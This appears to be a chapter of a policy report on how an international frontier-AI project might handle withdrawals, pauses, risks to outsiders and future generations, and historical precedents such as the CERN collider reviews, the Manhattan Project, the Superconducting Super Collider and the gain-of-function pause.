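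Countries are more likely to leave an international organisation when they want very different policies from the other members. A government that saw little danger in AI would disagree in this way whenever the others wanted to pause. Countries whose power is declining are also more likely to leave, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. A member with a shrinking share of the world's chips might therefore threaten to leave early. Nationalism and populism do not consistently predict withdrawal. Organisations usually survive the loss of a member, but they are more likely to collapse if a founder leaves. The countries best able to build frontier AI alone would probably be founders.

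### Notice periods

A treaty can slow departures by requiring notice. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that 60% of them had an exit clause, most often with twelve or six months' notice, but more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. If a country has a right to withdraw and the treaty sets no notice period, the default in international law is twelve months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016).

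Finke recommends a four-month withdrawal period for an agreement to limit frontier AI, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements used for comparison. The period is short because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to match the members, who would need to be able to leave before it overtook them. Four months is about how long the fastest data centre took to build.

If no outside country could develop frontier AI, however, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. A project with no rivals anywhere would be in that situation. Finke points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and guns. No signatory could end it for about 14 years, and ending it required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936.

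A country could still leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A country can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, although legal scholars disagree about how broadly that argument applies. A government that had come to believe AI was safe might make that argument.

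A notice period can keep a member from leaving. In the earlier example, a member that had to wait four months could recover only 2.4 units from a ten-month pause instead of 4. Because 2.4 is less than its F of 3, it would stay for the whole pause. Each extra month of notice adds a month to the longest pause the member would accept.

Unlike a penalty, a long notice period may also encourage countries to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that governments are more willing to sign when they know that they can eventually leave and that others can't leave suddenly. A notice period also allows time for a change of government. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the departure until the day after the 2020 election. His successor rejoined,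 and the country was out for only 107 days.

A government could get around the delay by giving notice at the first warning sign, before the project had decided whether to pause. Spain gave CERN notice of withdrawal in 1968, then asked the council to suspend the notice while Spain considered staying. If an AI project allowed this, every member could keep a notice ready as a standing threat. A member with chips and model weights at home could also ignore the notice period and start training, if it accepted the damage to its reputation.

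### When a cautious member threatens to leave

A government that thinks the project is reckless could threaten to leave unless the project pauses, but this threat would usually be weaker than an impatient member's threat to leave if it does pause. An impatient member can defeat a pause by leaving and continuing to train models, whereas the project can carry on without a cautious member. The cautious member would also lose its vote and its access to information, and its people would still be exposed to the danger.

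The departure of a worried government could even make the project less careful. Hirschman saw something similar in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad although customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the railway could rely on public money to cover its losses. If the most worried governments left an AI project, the remaining members would be less worried on average, and a vote to pause would be harder to win.

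A cautious member has more influence if it can take away something the project needs. The loss of American money helped delay ITER but did not end it. Chips could matter more than money, because according to Belfield, only one to three companies can do the work at many steps of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could stay in the project and withhold those machines until the project paused. Hirschman discussed such boycotts as a mixture of exit and voice, since participants promise to come back if the policy changes.

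A Dutch boycott would work slowly, because the project could keep training on the chips it already had. The Netherlands would also lose export income and risk retaliation. If the United States threatened to leave over a pause and the Netherlands threatened a boycott unless the project paused, the project would probably give in to the United States, because an American exit would have effects sooner. A boycott would be more useful for limiting the build-up of computing power before a crisis.

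Members could act faster if they held keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Finke describes proposals under which any signatory could halt development by withholding its key, and Forethought would give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches. A small country could then stop the project without leaving it. But a government could also use its key to win a trade dispute, or withhold it until the others paid. Members might therefore resist giving every government a key. Finke cautiously assumes that no such system exists.

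Notice periods would also restrict cautious members. If a government had to keep supplying money and chips for four months after concluding that the project was unsafe, it could help build much more dangerous models. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of software tasks that models can complete would more than double in those four months. A treaty could avoid this by letting members suspend their contributions at once while requiring notice before they resumed frontier training on their own.

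## Whether members would count risks to outsiders and future generations

Members of a joint project can vote, argue and threaten to leave, but most of the people exposed to its risks could not. The nine countries that Forethought names as founders of an allied project have about 9% of the world's population. Economists call a harm that falls on people who had no part in a decision an externality, and people tend to do too much of whatever causes one. For example, a factory puts more waste in a river than it would if it owned the farms downstream.

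### How much extra risk members would take

Suppose that continuing frontier development brings the world gains worth G, with a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost the world L. Counting everyone, it is worth continuing as long as p is below G/L. Members who count only themselves receive a share b of the gains. If the catastrophe hurts everyone equally, they suffer a share s of the loss, where s is their share of the world's population. They therefore continue as long as p is below

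(b × G) / (s × L)

The members' risk limit is b/s times the limit for the whole world, where b is their share of the gains and s is their share of the population. Members with 15% of the population and 60% of the gains would tolerate four times as much risk as the world as a whole. The other 85% of humanity, with 40% of the gains, would tolerate less than half of the world's limit if they could choose. The members' limit is 8.5 times as high as the outsiders'.

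These figures assume that everyone agrees on the probability, that nobody is averse to risk, and that a unit of gain or loss matters equally whoever receives it. They also assume that members are completely selfish. If members gave outsiders a tenth of the weight they gave themselves, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.7, and at half weight it would fall to 1.4.

But the ratio leaves out K, the disruption from stopping, which would fall mostly on members. If the figures in the first worked example of the pause condition are worldwide totals, a pause benefits the world if it cuts the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Selfish members would count only 15 of the 100 units lost in a catastrophe and 0.24 of the 0.4 units of delayed benefits, but all 0.3 units of disruption, so a pause would benefit them only if it cut the risk by more than 3.6 points. The pause in that example cuts the risk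 by one point, so selfish members would reject it even though it would benefit the world.

### Catastrophes that spare the members

A catastrophe that kills everyone kills the members too, so they may not need to care about anyone else to want to prevent it. This argument is strong when the danger is large and the members believe in it. If delayed medical gains were the only reason not to pause for a year, the pause would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile for the world as a whole, and by about 0.29 points for members who expected 60% of the lives saved to be their own. Selfish and impartial boards would disagree only about pauses that cut the risk by an amount between those two figures.

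Self-interest is a much less reliable reason to pause when the harm falls mainly on outsiders. If members suffered 2% of the harm and took 60% of the gains, they would tolerate 30 times the risk that the world as a whole would.

Lost livelihoods could easily follow this pattern. If AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila, much of the profit would go to companies in member countries, whose governments could tax it to support their own unemployed. Misuse could follow it too, because members would probably get the best defensive tools first, which would give criminals a reason to attack countries that had to wait. A loss of political power is worse still from the outsiders' point of view, because members may gain from it, and selfish members would then have no reason to pause. A country that relied on the project for its hospitals and defence would have to accept the project's terms, and even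 generous terms would leave it dependent.

Outsiders alive today can protest, withhold trade or ask to join, but future people can't vote, bargain, leave or punish anyone for ignoring them. Parents and grandparents speak for them to some extent, but few people feel much for a descendant 500 years away. A government that discounts harms after the next election will probably discount harms in the next century at least as much.

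### How much future people count

Some philosophers hold that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, takes this view and offers a deliberately crude estimate of how many future lives extinction would prevent. If 10 billion people at a time lived for 100 years each until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive at any one time. By that estimate, a one-year pause that led to 6 million deaths would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by six in 100 billion.

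Others hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, people who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the absence of their descendants does not make it worse. This avoids counting enormous numbers of possible people, but the view is hard to apply to future people who will exist, because large decisions change who meets whom and which children are born. If a reckless project left the world miserable, the people born into it might owe their existence to the recklessness, which makes it hard to explain how it wronged them.

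Kent suggests choosing between these positions by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. People who say yes must put a high value on the generations that would follow the survivors. Kent also thinks part of the loss would be ours, because our lives have value largely as part of a continuing human history. A board that accepted this could give the future substantial weight without counting every possible person equally.

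Even a board that counted future people could make them nearly disappear by discounting. The table applies several yearly rates to Kent's estimate.

| Discount rate | What a billion years is worth, in present years | Future lives, in present lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion | 100 million billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| 1% | 100 | 10 billion |
| 3% | 33 | 3.3 billion |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the whole future counts for less than the people alive today, and preventing one death now is worth as much as preventing 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Economists have a good reason to discount money, since richer descendants will need an extra dollar less, but being richer doesn't make their deaths matter less. A better reason for discounting lives is that humanity might die out anyway. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1% a year for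 this reason, and at that rate the future still outweighs the present by more than ten to one.

### The safety reviews at Brookhaven and CERN

Particle physicists have had to judge whether their own machines might destroy the world. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions could create a black hole, or shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. The reviewers focused mainly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

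Brookhaven commissioned a review from four physicists at other institutions. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a dangerous strangelet required four separate things to be true, all of them unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon had survived something like 10<sup>28</sup> similar collisions between iron nuclei, produced by cosmic rays hitting its surface.

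Kent objected to how the physicists described the limits they drew from the Moon, though he did not dispute the theory. In the first version of the review, they wrote that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, they removed the remark, tightened the limit tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to renew the government's authorisation, which had rested partly on the original version.

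A CERN panel that also studied RHIC put the risk of catastrophe below two in 100 million over ten years and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. A risk at that limit would add up to one expected catastrophe over that time. The panel's limit on the risk of a slower catastrophe, which might destroy the Earth at any time in the next billion years, was 100 times higher, and the panel called that safe too. Nearly all the victims of a slow catastrophe would be people not yet born.

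The first of the panel's limits allows 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders. The panel's leader called the expected-deaths calculation "absurd". His objection was partly right, because the limits were upper bounds and the true risk may have been zero. But Kent's comparison is fair as a reply to anyone who claims, as the panel did, that the limits alone are reassuring enough. British rules for nuclear waste allowed a yearly risk of about one in a million of an accident that might kill five people. Scaled up to the whole world, that standard implies a limit of about 10<sup>-15</sup> a year, or 10<sup>-22</sup> if future lives count equally. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

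CERN then had to assess its own Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Only one of the six physicists who wrote the first review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), worked at CERN, according to the review's catalogue entry. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat", Physics World reported. For the second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's management turned mostly to its own staff. Four of the five authors were in CERN's theory division. The five estimated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10<sup>31</sup> in the visible universe. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. They therefore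 also relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes.

The conclusion that colliders were safe stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. The 2003 review answered that any black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned it. John Ellis, first-named author on the 2008 review, later said that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion", though he accepted that people had a right to see CERN demonstrate its safety.

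The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* records that the president of the CERN Council, where the member states sit, asked the committee to check the 2008 review. The committee appointed a panel of five physicists and endorsed their report. This was a real check on CERN's management, but everyone involved was a physicist advising CERN, and the outsiders who shared the risk had no formal part in it.

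### What the critics calculated

Richard Posner, a US federal judge, discussed colliders in a 2004 book that also covered asteroids, climate change and bioterrorism (reviewed in Parson's *The Big One*, 2007). Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) sets out Posner's cost-benefit calculation for the RHIC collider. In that calculation, the benefits over ten years are $2.1 billion and the costs are $1.7 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 trillion adds an expected loss of $0.5 billion, which results in a net loss of $100 million.

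Posner valued each life at only $50,000, because people pay little to avoid tiny risks, and then doubled the total to allow for future generations. Without that doubling, RHIC would show a net gain of about $150 million instead of a loss. To show how fragile the calculation is, Johnson changes the inputs slightly and gets a gain of $1.1 billion. With a more usual $5 million per life, the expected loss would be $30 billion, counting only people now alive. Any AI project that tried to settle the question by cost-benefit analysis could likewise choose inputs that gave the answer it wanted.

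Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a different problem. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the true figure is about one in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

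One of the RHIC arguments did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues praised the LHC review for using several arguments that would all have to fail, but they did not think it should settle the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the review was unsound. The chance of disaster given an unsound review would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

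A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics replies that a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth taking if it made every life better by about a billionth. This argument is persuasive if only living people count. If future generations count too, then on Kent's figures the LHC would have to make every present life about 1% better to justify that risk, unless its benefits also lasted for a billion years.

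The physicists were very probably right about the colliders, but they had billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence, and an AI board would have no such record. The dispute over billionths also matters less for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The way the laboratories handled the question is more relevant. They chose the reviewers and set no limit on acceptable risk beforehand, although nobody stood to make a fortune from the answer. The members of an AI project would have much more to gain from a reassuring answer.

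### Why the lawsuits failed

Several people tried to stop the LHC in court, and none got a full hearing on the physics. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the launch in 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), two men sued the American agencies that had helped pay for CERN's collider. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" but found that the court had no jurisdiction. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that speculative fear was not an injury. It added that a ruling against the United States would change nothing, because the country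 was only an observer on CERN's council and had no control over the collider.

German courts came closest to ruling on the merits. The Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). Two years later, an administrative court in Münster ruled that she had given no reason to doubt CERN's own safety reports (*German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2012). The judges may well have been right, but a court that relies on a laboratory's own assessment offers little help to an outsider who wants to challenge it.

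Johnson thinks judges could do better by examining the people instead of the physics. They could ask how new the theory is, how often earlier assurances have failed, and whether the reviewers' careers depend on the answer. American courts have occasionally stopped dangerous work on such uncertain grounds. In 1946, an appeals court sided with a railway that feared a coal mine would cause a landslide, even though a fatal one was unlikely. But an AI project set up by treaty would probably have immunity like CERN's unless its founders waived it.

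### Remedies and their record

Admitting more countries is the most direct way to lower the ratio. If members had half the world's population and 75% of the gains, they would tolerate 1.5 times the world's risk instead of four times. But this works only if the new members can influence decisions. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have a majority of the votes with about 4% of the world's people. If Americans received 30% of the gains and the US government considered only Americans, its ratio would be about seven, however many countries joined.

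Seats for non-members would require members to give up less, and would probably achieve less. The United States had a seat at CERN, helped to fund the LHC and built some of its magnets, but had no control. Observers can learn of a danger and tell the public, which is useful if the project would otherwise keep it secret. To affect the decision, they would need a vote, or at least a right to demand an outside review. Posner proposed a permanent expert body to inform public debate about such risks, but the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* notes that the American public had no formal chance to comment before the collider experiments.

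Benefit sharing lowers b. Cutting members' share from 60% to 30% would halve their ratio to two, and cutting it to 15% would lower it to one. Outsiders would have more to gain and so would be more eager to continue, which means that sharing brings the two groups' incentives closer without making the world as a whole more cautious. Belfield proposes that an international AI agency promote access and share benefits as well as check safeguards. The promise to share has to be credible, because members who expect to break it will act as if b were still 60%. COVAX, the scheme to share COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered only about half of that, partly because rich countries had bought so much of the early supply.

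Liability would make members pay for harm to outsiders. States have accepted this rule for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches one must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if the country was not careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A similar rule could work for cyberattacks or accidents with identifiable victims. It would be harder to apply to lost jobs, and useless against extinction because no one would be left to bring or pay a claim. Future people could not collect compensation either, and courts rarely award it for never having been born.

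The remaining option is to appoint someone to speak for future generations. Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for this in 2007, with power to investigate complaints, comment on bills and intervene against projects that threatened the environment. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, Hungary merged the position into the general ombudsman's office, where a deputy with weaker powers took over the work.

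Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations but has no veto. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had supported. The first minister gave the cost as one reason and said he would have refused it on environmental grounds anyway, so the commissioner may have influenced the decision but was not clearly decisive.

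A guardian for future people in an AI project would face a harder case than a proposed road. It would have to ask living voters to give up cures and income for people who might never exist, and most of its evidence would come from the project's own staff. A founding treaty could protect the office better than Hungarian law did by requiring every member's consent to abolish it. The treaty could also give the guardian its own technical staff and access to the models. But members that expect to want the project's benefits quickly have little reason to create a guardian strong enough to delay them.

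## When governments have halted advanced programmes without a foreign rival

Incentives only roughly predict what governments do, so their past behaviour is also useful evidence. The United States has several times had to decide whether to continue advanced work when no other country was racing it, and it has ended two programmes while rivals continued theirs. None of these programmes closely resembles frontier AI, but together they give some idea of what makes a government stop.

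### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In late November 1944, Alsos, an intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies looking for German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States carried out the first test in July and dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

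One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project. In *Rotblat Account*, he says his doubts began at Los Alamos in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany at the time. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking this long, the Germans were unlikely to be ahead. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he kept working unhappily because the Germans might still have found a shortcut, until he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb programme.

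Security officers then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He agreed to say instead he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

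Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but thought leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat believed all these scientists together were a minority, and that most of their colleagues were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

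This is one man's recollection, written 40 years later. Still, only the argument about Japan depends on having an enemy. Curiosity and ambition would be just as strong in an AI project without rivals.

The government had its own reasons to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. This corresponds to K in the pause condition, the disruption and embarrassment of stopping. That summer, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory warned that a surprise attack on Japan could start a nuclear arms race, and about 70 signed a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused public terms. But they were objecting to the bomb's use, and by then it was almost ready.

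The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the United States was still at war and Groves, at least, already saw the Soviet Union as the next opponent. But the project had lost its original justification, which was to beat Germany, and its leaders already had another. A consolidated AI project founded to beat China could probably find a new justification too.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

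In 1989 Congress agreed to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator in a 52-mile circular tunnel under Texas. Its expected cost rose from $5.9 billion that year to $8.2 billion the next and nearly $11 billion by 1993.

Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC* recounts that the House of Representatives voted to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider in June 1992 and again in June 1993. The Senate saved it both times. On 19 October 1993 the House voted against it again, by 282 to 143 according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). This time the decision held, and nobody has revived the project. By then contractors had dug about 15 miles of tunnel, and the collider had cost about $2 billion, including money from Texas.

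Safety played no part in the vote against the collider. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), written about a week later, lists the rising cost, the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping and the lack of foreign money among the causes. Sherwood Boehlert, who co-led the campaign against the collider, called the project "good science" that the country could not afford.

Congress cancelled the collider despite the $2 billion already spent, which is some evidence that sunk costs don't always keep a programme going. But finishing it would have taken roughly another $9 billion, so Congress saved far more by stopping than it wrote off. Cancelling was also easier because most of the large contracts had gone to five states, and representatives from the other 45 had less to lose.

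### The pause on virus experiments

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research. Supporters say the work helps them recognise dangerous strains before they evolve naturally, while critics fear an enhanced virus could escape and start a pandemic.

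The United States was not racing a foreign government when it paused funding for high-risk virus research. The pause followed two accidents at government laboratories, one with anthrax and one with avian flu, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Neither accident involved an enhanced virus. Scientists had been arguing about the danger for years, and flu researchers had voluntarily stopped similar experiments from January 2012 to January 2013, but the government halted its funding only after the accidents.

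The U.S. Government (2014) announced a process of expert review and public consultation that was supposed to take less than a year but took 38 months. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, so every delay in writing the policy prolonged the pause.

The pause also had many gaps. Work under government contracts stopped, but scientists who already had grants were only asked to pause voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. After two months, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let five MERS studies and two influenza studies resume (CIDRAP, *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014*, 2014). Of the 21 projects paused at the start, 10 eventually received funding through exemptions.

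The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such research, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. NIH's director, Francis Collins, did not consider the framework a particularly significant change. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long warned about the experiments, called it a small step forward. He wanted the government to refuse to fund the experiments and to extend the moratorium to private money.

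A much stricter policy came after COVID-19, which some people believe began with a laboratory leak. The government issued broader rules in 2024, and in May 2025 the White House ordered tighter ones. But in September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a notice the agency had issued in June 2025 on ending or suspending projects.

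The US government finally issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness office, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and creates an independent review body. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the ensuing dispute, describes seven banned categories, including work that makes pathogens spread more easily and work that revives extinct ones. An institution that breaks the rules can lose new federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

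Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain stopped. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even Lipsitch thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too strict or too lax. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, says it is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. The government first paused the experiments with generous exemptions, then 12 years later imposed a ban that may also stop much harmless work. The strictness of the rules did not follow closely from new evidence about the experiments in either case.

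### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The technique was about a year old. The biologists worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might infect people, though no accident had happened. Laboratories around the world appear to have complied.

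In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the revised guidelines, which still exist, with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

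Asilomar is the clearest case of insiders stopping because of danger alone. They stopped before anybody got hurt and agreed on conditions for restarting. But they gave up very little, because the halt lasted only about seven months, hardly anybody had invested in the technique, and other experiments could continue. The people who saw the danger could also stop the work themselves, whereas a worried researcher in a consolidated AI project would have to persuade a board or a president.

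### Two halts with rivals still active

Richard Nixon ended the 26-year-old American biological weapons programme in November 1969, although the Soviet Union had one too. A government review had concluded that germ weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They were also cheap, so developing them further might mostly help weaker countries threaten the United States. Public anger also contributed, especially after a nerve-gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. In the pause condition, R was above zero but small, because nuclear weapons would still deter a Soviet attack.

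The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpile by 1973 and joined a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

In March 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, on which the government had spent roughly $1 billion. Concorde and a Soviet airliner were already making test flights. Nixon wanted to continue, but the Senate voted against the aircraft by 51 to 46. Opponents objected to the expense, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In 1969 an expert panel appointed by Nixon had recommended withdrawing the money, and the White House had kept its report secret. In May 1971 the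 House voted narrowly to revive the project, but the Senate refused. Britain, bound by a treaty with France, kept building Concorde.

### The six cases compared

| Programme | Rival at the time | Main reason for the decision | Who decided | Spent beforehand | Length of the halt | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | None close to a bomb, but war with Japan | Winning the war | President and army | Nearly $2 billion | No halt | – |
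| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union | Low military value | President | 26 years of funding | Permanent | – |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Britain and France, Soviet Union | Cost, noise and pollution | Congress | About $1 billion | Permanent | – |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No state | Scientists' warnings | Scientists | Very little | 7 months | Safety rules |
| Super Collider, 1993 | CERN, in science only | Cost | Congress | About $2 billion | Permanent | – |
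| Virus experiments, 2014 | No state | Laboratory accidents, after years of warnings | White House | Grants for about 20 projects | 38 months, with exemptions | A new review process |

### Do governments stop for cost or for danger?

Cost or low value was the main reason for three of the five halts, and danger for the other two. This count is weak evidence because there are so few cases and several involved mixed motives. The size of the programmes is more informative. The two halts made because of danger affected small research projects and lasted about three years or less. No government in the six cases stopped a programme costing billions mainly because insiders had said it was dangerous. NASA twice grounded the Space Shuttle for more than two years, but only after a crew had died.

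In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys a much wider range of abandoned technologies, where the motives were similarly mixed. They included infighting, diplomatic haggling and a belief that the technology would not work, although in a few cases governments seem to have held back because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. In an AI case from the early 1990s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, dropped a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

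Halting a project because it has produced little of value is a poor substitute for pausing it for safety. Legislators lose patience with a project when its results disappoint, and an AI project with disappointing models is probably less dangerous than one whose models are improving quickly. Legislators would therefore be least likely to cut the project's budget when a pause mattered most.

Representative Sherwood Boehlert argued for cancelling the Superconducting Super Collider by telling the House that its costs were "immediate, real, uncontrolled, and escalating" while its benefits were distant and theoretical. The same reasoning would favour continuing a successful AI project, because the sacrifices of a pause would be immediate and the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would be theoretical.

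### Does losing a rival weaken support?

The end of the Cold War gave Congress less reason to pay for the collider. Congress had long funded particle physics partly as insurance, in case the field produced another discovery as important as the atomic bomb. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding the collider if it had strengthened national security in a contest with a power like the Soviet Union, but "we face no such threat." Kevles considers the loss of this connection to national security far more important to the cancellation than the new members of Congress or the lack of foreign money.

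Michael Riordan, a physicist and historian, has partly moved away from that explanation. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasizes the end of the Cold War. Riordan (2016) still lists it among the main causes, along with cost overruns and the lack of foreign partners, but concludes that the collider was too big for one country. The causes are hard to separate because the Soviet Union collapsed in the same years that the cost estimates nearly doubled and the economy went into recession. Cost alone may not explain the decision. At a 2001 panel covered by the American Physical Society, one speaker pointed out that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still received the money to finish.

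The collider also had a rival of sorts in CERN, which was planning an accelerator for much of the same science. This competition encouraged American physicists to keep their design large. When one of them proposed a cheaper version, others worried that Congress would ask why they did not just join CERN. So a friendly competitor can make a programme more ambitious without persuading legislators to fund it.

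Other programmes fit the pattern. NASA cancelled three planned lunar landings in 1970, the year after it beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons around 1990, as the Soviet and Cuban threat in the region faded and its government prepared to give up power. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their nuclear weapons ambitions as they ended their rivalry.

But the Manhattan Project and the International Space Station both kept their funding after losing their rivals. Like the collider, the station began as a Cold War project and was far over budget. In June 1993 it survived in the House by a single vote, and that autumn the White House brought Russia in as a partner, which gave it a new purpose. AIP adds that the station supported many more jobs than the collider, in more places.

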